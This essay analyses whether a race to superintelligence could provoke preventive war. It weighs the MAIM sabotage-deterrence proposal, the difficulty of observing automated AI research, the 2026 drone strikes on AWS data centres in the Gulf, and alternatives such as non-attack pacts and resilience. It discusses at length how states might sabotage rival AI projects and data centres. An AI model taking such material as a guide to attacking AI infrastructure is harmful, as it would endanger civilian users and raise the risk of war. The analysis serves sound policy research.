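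Fearon also doubts that faster economic growth would change much. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match that the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. On this view p′ stays well above zero, and Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a pre-emptive attack.

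Fearon's argument is weakest where the defender has little time to respond. He accepts that AI could make a first strike against today's nuclear forces more likely to succeed, and that the race to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. He also thinks better targeting could help a state seize territory in some circumstances, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A lead in AI could therefore matter a good deal without being decisive. But a state that fears for Taiwan has less reason to risk nuclear war than one that fears for its own survival.

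A state that can catch up by stealing a rival's model has less reason to bomb the rival's project. Replying to Wildeford and Delaney's point about theft in the comments on their article, a reader who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that stealing a model may itself be a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Even if so, it still gives the thief less reason to bomb. Theft is a poorer substitute for an attack if the thief lacks the chips to run the model, or if the rival's AI is improving so fast that a stolen copy is soon out of date.

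Patell and Guest consider whether a state with a decisive lead could reassure the others. They reject the assumption that its promises would be worthless, but give two reasons why they would be unusually hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today, such as a forfeited sum of money, may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The leaders who make a promise may also change their minds or lose office before they have to keep it. Complete reassurance is probably impossible if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, but a rival that is unsure needs only enough reassurance to make an attack look like the worse risk. In the example above, halving the chance that the United States would use such an advantage cuts q from 20 to 15 percent.

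### No equivalent of a first bomb test

A nuclear programme has recognisable milestones, such as a reactor starting up or a first test, while AI companies release slightly better models every few months and sell them to ordinary customers, many of them abroad. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at an acceptable cost, and outsiders might not be able to tell when AGI had arrived.

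Fearon makes a similar point about weapons. An AI may have a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, but people still have to build factories, agree on designs and train soldiers. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assumes that AGI will need more than a few years to spread through large economies and armed forces. Powell showed that bargaining is most likely to fail when power shifts quickly, so a change over several years would give the two sides time to make concessions.

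Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the dangerous change would happen inside a company before it had anything to sell. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old speed. This is a good answer to the claim that a small lead must stay small, but a weaker one to Fearon, because five extra years of research do not supply five extra years of factory output.

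The speed of AI progress affects a rival's opportunity to attack as well as its motive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a transition of that length would probably give China time to notice and respond, but a sudden jump might take it by surprise. Such a jump would give China the strongest reason to attack but might leave it no time to do so.

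### Whether leaders would believe the forecasts

A government will not risk war over superintelligence unless it takes the idea seriously. Wildeford and Delaney think its leaders would need to be very confident, since most people regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that many policymakers will dismiss the danger as science fiction. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks on it even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to AI as American ones. Somebody is therefore likely to draw up plans, but governments never use many of the plans they make. The United States, for example, drew up plans to attack China's nuclear sites in the 1960s and never carried them out.

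The evidence about Chinese thinking is mixed. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Its developer, DeepMind, is a British company owned by Google, but the writers repeatedly treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they may fear an American company's AI even if the US government has little control over it.

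CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy their work and put it to use faster, a plan that an attack would spoil. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. CNAS reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. None of this suggests that China was then preparing to attack American AI projects, although it would probably have kept such preparations secret.

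Some of the most explicit talk of an attack has come from the American side. CNAS, a think tank, recommends that Washington rehearse intervening against a Chinese AGI project to work out when and how it might step in. The OECD added the report to its public list of AI incidents and hazards as *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). According to the AI-generated entry, many people criticised the suggestion as reckless. The recommendation shows that American specialists are considering force against a rival that is behind the United States, though it does not show what the government intends.

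### Who would be likelier to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash for RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines whether AI would lead to preventive war. It considers how large and fast a shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose and whether conflict seems inevitable anyway, and applies these questions to three scenarios. According to the abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, war is unlikely in absolute terms, but a state seems relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

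The two-period model gives one reason a state might attack. Suppose a state already has AGI and would win a war now with probability p = 0.9, but its chance will fall to p′ = 0.5 once a rival catches up. Then 2p − 1 − p′ is 0.3, so it attacks if the combined war costs are below 0.3. A state that is behind and expects its chances to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 faces a drop of the same size, but its result is −0.1, so it doesn't attack, whatever the war costs. The leader has more to gain from fighting now because it would probably win. In the best precedent, however, the United States did not attack the Soviet programme while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949.

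The RAND finding reverses the emphasis of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mainly about states that fear falling behind. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme of the debate about how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and others at RAND at the other. The two sides are closer on what would make an attack likely. According to the RAND study, which Clark (2025) quotes in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

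Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concluded from this that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but that not telling them seems irresponsible. A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives his worry some support. Participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants were not risking a real war, so the exercise is better evidence that such beliefs make people more aggressive than of how far they would go.

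Uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more or less willing to attack. A RAND summary that an Argentine defence university reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues by contrast that racing makes companies careless, and warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also count preventive war among the risks of a race, though they doubt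 that the winner could dominate everyone else. A rival that believed the winner could do so might still start a war to prevent it.

### How close is automated AI research?

An intelligence recursion requires AI that can do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in 2025 AI was still assisting human researchers, but that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. Forecasts from that year differ widely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, whereas Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s. They disagree partly because Mueller's definition of AGI sets a higher bar by requiring it to improve itself without human help.

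Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that human-level AI is "probably three to five years away". The heads of AI companies have a commercial reason to sound optimistic. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a government cannot rest its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Their argument is a good reason to watch the companies closely, but a forecast alone is weak grounds for risking a war.

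Even a government that knew how well a rival's AI performed could misjudge how near a recursion was. Suppose an AI must complete five tasks in a row to finish a research project, with one attempt at each. If it succeeds at 25 percent of such tasks, it has a 0.1 percent chance of finishing the project. At 50 percent the chance is 3 percent, and at 80 percent it is about 33 percent. The true chances would probably be higher, because an AI can often try again and errors on related tasks are not independent. Even so, an AI that looks hopeless at whole projects could become useful at them after a fairly small improvement on each task.

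Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble tracking progress towards AGI precisely. CNAS wants the United States to track both the resources that go into AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. What a state learns this way could either reassure or alarm it. In Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, a rival waits if it learns that a project is still at an early stage. If an AI company stopped disclosing how much of its research AI was doing, foreign governments might suspect that recursive self-improvement had begun.

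## Could the threat of sabotage restrain AI development?

A government with that suspicion could secretly sabotage the rival's project, or threaten to and hope the threat is enough. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on the threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks in an escalation ladder, which gives the rival another chance to back down at each step. A state would begin with covert sabotage and could go on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

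*Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by David Abecassis, argues that the threat of sabotage would not work. MIRI does not object to force in principle. In 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's objection to MAIM is that it fails the usual tests of deterrence. The threatening state must be able to see when its rival goes too far, and both must know what counts as too far. The threatening state also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The harm it threatens must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about being harmed at all. The nuclear record suggests one more condition, that the rival must expect its enemies to leave it alone if it holds back.

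Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with Cold War nuclear deterrence. Everyone can see a missile attack coming and knows who launched it, and the victim can almost certainly hit back. They doubt that any of this holds for attacks on AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because a state disrupts a rival's project when the project itself threatens it. Writing in September 2025, five months before the second war with Iran, they called this "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They are right that nuclear programmes are a better comparison than nuclear arsenals, but threats against nuclear programmes have a much more mixed record of preventing war than nuclear deterrence does.

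### Seeing the project

The data centres that train the most advanced AI are about as hard to hide as a reactor. Hendrycks and Khoja say these sites hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and are too large and give off too much heat for a state to put them underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that data centres will stay this hard to hide, because developers may learn to spread their computing over many sites or build concealed ones.

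An outsider can know where a data centre is and still know little about the work inside. At an enrichment plant, an inspector can take a sample, measure its share of uranium-235 and work out how far it is from weapons grade. But the same AI chips can be used to serve customers in the morning and run research experiments in the afternoon, and satellite images cannot show which kind of work is under way.

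The pace of AI research is hard to judge even from inside a company, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2026. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed internal results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

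Depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, the pace had risen by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9. At the low end, Anthropic would need 11 months to make what used to be a year's progress, which would cause little alarm. At the high end, it would need about four months. When the team included other companies' models, the original estimate fell to 1.4.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

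A foreign government's spies might be able to read what METR was not free to publish. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says that major powers are already tracking their rivals' AI closely. But METR's team had read the redacted evidence and could ask employees to explain it, and still could not narrow the range much. A foreign government with stolen documents would have the same doubts and nobody to ask, and if it was already frightened, it might assume the worst.

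Under MAIM, states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs the threat to see the work but cannot credibly threaten to punish work it cannot see. It could instead threaten things it can see, such as ordinary data centres or other industries, but governments have good reason to resist such blackmail. Iran accepted wider inspections in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. After the bombing of June 2025, inspectors lost most of the access they still had.

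### Agreeing what counts as too far

Hendrycks has proposed an intelligence recursion as a red line, the point at which rivals would respond with sabotage. He expects the recursion to last long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

MIRI objects that companies will approach this line in small steps. Suppose each new model makes AI research 10 percent faster than the last one did. No single release looks like a reason for war, but after ten of them research is going 2.6 times as fast. A rival that responds after the third release seems to be overreacting, but if it waits until the tenth, it may be too late. A company also can't easily stay away from the line while it improves its products, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training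 as people find better ways to use it.

Nuclear red lines are blurred as well. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define what it means to manufacture a weapon, and Israel and American intelligence interpreted Iran's weapons research very differently in 2025. But nuclear negotiators could bargain over quantities, such as kilograms of uranium and enrichment percentages. Negotiators could similarly count AI chips, but they have no agreed unit for measuring how much of its research a company has handed over to AI.

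Anthropic had set its own early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review was published in November, nearly four months after that date. If a company and a reviewer with access to its private data can disagree over a threshold the company wrote itself, a rival government would struggle to prove that anyone had crossed a vaguer one.

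Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. Courts also work with vague words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja add that if all other communication fails, a state can use a mild act of sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far.

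The power grid is a doubtful parallel, because a blackout is sudden and obvious, and hardly anyone could mistake it for ordinary business. The idea of sabotage as a message also conflicts with their argument that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, since the risk of disruption is enough to deter. The risk may deter, but an anonymous attack cannot convey a demand. Engineers who lose a week's work to a hidden fault may blame themselves, as the designers of fast16 seem to have intended, and their government will not learn that another state wants it to stop.

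### Being able to stop it

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already cripple one another's AI projects. They point to exposed data centres, poor security and the supply chains for the best AI chips, which they consider so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a company racing its competitors would rather spend on research.

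MIRI expects sabotage to slow projects but not to stop them. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could then resume from the last sound copy. Malicious software that destroys hardware has to reach machines of different makes in many places, and the victim can limit the damage by turning off the power. Stuxnet broke only about 11 percent of the centrifuges at Natanz, even though they were nearly identical machines in one plant.

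Abecassis also draws on two exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players act as governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development altogether. He admits that this is a small sample, and the results partly reflect what the people who ran the games believed sabotage could do.

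A state that is able to attack may still hold back for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider this before attacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially the same American threat as proof that vague deterrence works. If it does work, it protects American data centres as well as the power grid. China might try to keep its attacks too small to provoke such a response, but they might then do too little damage to restrain American AI development.

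Better security would make this problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that improved surveillance and stronger defences may rule out covert sabotage, leaving MAIM to rest solely on the threat of missile strikes, which they call dangerously unstable. The leader in the earlier example puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and would accept a 10 percent risk of nuclear war to halve it. This leader might order a cyberattack with a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, but would reject a missile strike with a 15 percent risk.

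Once the rival is safe from cyberattack, the leader has no acceptable option left, so the threat is a bluff. But a more frightened leader, who puts the chance of disaster at 40 percent, can accept a 20 percent risk and may fire the missiles. The same defences could therefore make MAIM's threat either empty or far more dangerous, depending on how alarmed the other side is. A leader who saw the defences going up would also have a reason to attack before they were finished.

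MAIM's supporters want states to avoid this by leaving their AI projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting the projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation, and say a state that does so while refusing to negotiate would reveal its hostile intentions. But AI companies have ordinary reasons to improve their security, since a company that left itself open to foreign saboteurs for the sake of stability would also be open to criminals and competitors.

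### Making the delay last

Iranian drone strikes have provided some evidence of what a physical attack on data centres does. On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war began, drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon because it supported the US military.

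The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-fighting systems did further harm. Cloud companies prepare for outages by dividing each region into separate data centres, called zones, that can take over from one another. The UAE had three zones, and the attack disabled two at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the standard recovery plans failed because they assume that only one zone will go down.

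Many customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. Early in the outage, the news outlet EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the delivery service Talabat were running again, while the app of a large Abu Dhabi bank was still down. EnterpriseAM had moved its own website to AWS facilities abroad and restored the missing data by hand from local copies.

On 30 April Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In mid-September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

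A few drones put data centres out of use for more than six months, longer than the 2021 explosion at Natanz delayed enrichment there. But the attack interrupted much of the customers' work only briefly, because they could copy their data and rent computers elsewhere. Training a leading AI model would be harder to move, because it needs a very large number of advanced chips at once and few companies have that many to spare. The head of a company that works with AWS told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity already is.

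A government could also keep an AI project running at full speed after an attack by giving it chips taken from other users. Suppose a country's most advanced project uses half of its computing power, and an attack destroys 40 percent of the total. If the project bears its share of the loss, it runs at 60 percent of its former speed, and a year's work takes 20 months. If the government instead gives it five-sixths of the surviving chips, the project loses no time, and other users bear the whole loss. To be sure of slowing the project, an attacker would have to destroy more than half of the country's computing power, which would look much more like a general war.

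The table compares what an attacker would have to destroy in nuclear and AI programmes.

| Bottleneck | Visibility | Time to rebuild | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor for plutonium | High | Years | Low |
| Centrifuges for enriching uranium | Low if the state hides them | Months with spare machines | Moderate |
| AI chips in large data centres | High for the buildings, low for their use | More than six months for the AWS sites | Low, because supply is limited |
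| Trained AI model | Very low | Very short if a copy survives | Very high |

AI hardware is in some ways a better target than Iran's centrifuges, which Iran could make itself and install under a mountain. A trained model is a much worse target because, unlike enriched uranium, it can be copied, and a company can keep the copies in several countries. Attacks on chips and data centres can delay the next model, but the state keeps the one it already has. The attack may come too late if that model is good enough to automate research.

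The attacks in the Gulf are also likely to change how data centres are built. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE is considering putting them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja thought the size and heat of data centres made this difficult, and it may be too expensive for the largest ones. Iran likewise responded to sabotage at Natanz by digging at Pickaxe Mountain.

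### Leaving a state alone if it holds back

Even an effective threat may give a state no reason to stop its AI project. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made this point in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The state loses the project whether it gives it up or its rivals destroy it, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

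Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, and its rivals have a 70 percent chance of stopping it. Carrying on is then worth 30 on average. If giving up is worth nothing, the state carries on unless rivals who stop it would also punish it with a loss of more than about 43. MIRI worries about this extra punishment because it would have to come from attacks on targets outside the AI project, which are more likely to lead to war.

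Under MAIM, however, a state that holds back from a recursion could keep its ordinary AI industry. If that is worth 40 and carrying on is worth 30, the state does better to hold back, even without further punishment. This depends on how likely rivals are to stop the project. If they could stop it only half the time, carrying on would be worth 50. It also depends on whether rivals would spare a state that complied. If the state expects a one-in-four chance of losing its AI industry to an attack anyway, holding back is worth only 30, the same as carrying on.

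Iran lacked this assurance, because its enemies attacked it while its leader was, in the view of American intelligence, holding back from building a bomb. An AI power would have more reason to doubt such assurances, because its rivals would find it harder to tell whether it was complying. The two leading powers also could not give a full assurance by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear-armed country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

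MIRI concedes that leaders are often cautious and may give up a project that is likely to fail, even when the possible gain would in theory justify the risk. But a government that depends on private companies to develop AI may fear that restraining them would make it lose the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. If rivals threatened only its riskiest methods, the state would have a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on defences instead of research. This claim is more modest than the claim that MAIM could prevent superintelligence, and easier to believe, though it assumes that outsiders can tell which methods a company is using.

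In two formal models, the case for striking first depends heavily on what happens to the state that waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of mounting the strike, π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation if it does not. Greater damage from retaliation raises the prize needed to justify a strike, which gives a state more reason to wait. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must exceed about 122 when the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, and 1,020 when it has a 50 percent chance.

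In the same model's race to AGI, waiting is not safe. If the leader keeps control of its AI, it dominates the state that waited, and if it loses control, both are ruined. Greater danger therefore does much less to make either state careful. Sabotage could in principle deter them instead, but only if it worked reliably. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that AGI brings complete domination, which Fearon rejects.

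The other model gives more reason for hope. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause, to find how bad the consequences of racing must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. A state that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners. The paper also discusses earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather pause as long as the other does.

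The threat of sabotage could make states in a trust dilemma more willing to pause AI development. Suppose each state gets 10 if both pause and 3 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A state should then pause only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the other will. Now suppose a state that has paused can sabotage one that is racing, which cuts the racer's payoff from 8 to 5 and raises its own from 0 to 3. Pausing is then the better choice even if there is only a slight chance that the other state will pause too. MAIM's supporters are counting on an effect like this. But a state that has paused might also be sabotaged by mistake. If both states have paused and the mistake leaves the victim with 4, a state that expects to be the victim does better to race and get 5.

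### What governments could agree on instead

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders could check such limits more easily, and a state that crossed them would still be far from superintelligence. But these limits would also hold back AI that endangers nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines and suggest checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres.

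Nuclear inspectors have been good at accounting for material that states declare and much worse at finding what they hide. This suggests that verified limits on AI would probably be strongest for the largest data centres and weakest for scattered chips and better algorithms. Inspectors would also face the same conflict as METR did at Anthropic, where the most informative evidence could have helped competitors. Counting chips would reveal less about a company's methods than reading its research would, but also less about how close the company was to a recursion.

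The United States and China could agree not to attack each other's data centres and exchange lists of them, as India and Pakistan do each January for nuclear sites under an agreement signed in 1988. A state that held back would get some of the assurance it needs from such a pact. But the pact would also remove the upper steps of MAIM's escalation ladder, leaving only sabotage and cyberattacks, unless it covered those too.

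The Gulf attacks suggest that such a pact would be hard to define. Iran considered Amazon's data centres fair targets because of the company's links with the US military, but the same buildings also served banks and taxi apps. The 1988 agreement avoids that problem by covering civilian and military nuclear sites alike. A pact on AI could protect only the data centres that a state had opened to inspection. States would then have a reason to declare their sites, and their rivals would know that undeclared sites were unprotected.

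States could also give one another a way to halt AI development without bombs or malicious software. Wildeford and Delaney mention agreements to build more specialised AI infrastructure, or even to leave it vulnerable. A tidier version might use chips that stopped working unless both governments renewed a permit every month. Either side could then stop a project that frightened it and let it restart if the fear proved groundless, which would be impossible if the data centre had been bombed. But a government might also refuse to renew the permit during a quarrel over trade or Taiwan. The arrangement would do nothing about hidden chips, and any third party that learned to interfere with the permits could shut down both countries' AI.

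Some researchers at RAND favour nearly the opposite approach. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, which they think would deter conflict over AI without disrupting American progress. A state that expects to ride out a rival's breakthrough or an attack on its own data centres has less reason to strike first.

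Resilience and MAIM are hard to combine because defences that reassure a state also make its AI project harder for others to stop. Resilience looks like the better choice if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would keep a state reasonably safe from a rival with superintelligence. If he is wrong, a rival that could no longer disrupt the project might see missiles as its last resort. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version, in which the United States would protect its AI projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but note that it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, the outcome a rival would fear.

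Wildeford and Delaney point out that an American president who accepted limits under a Chinese threat could also look weak at home. Limits that both sides presented as a bargain would be easier to defend, but bargains take time. India and Pakistan needed three years to turn a spoken promise into a signed agreement and two more to bring it into force. A recursion might last only months, so governments would have to settle most of the terms before anyone started one.
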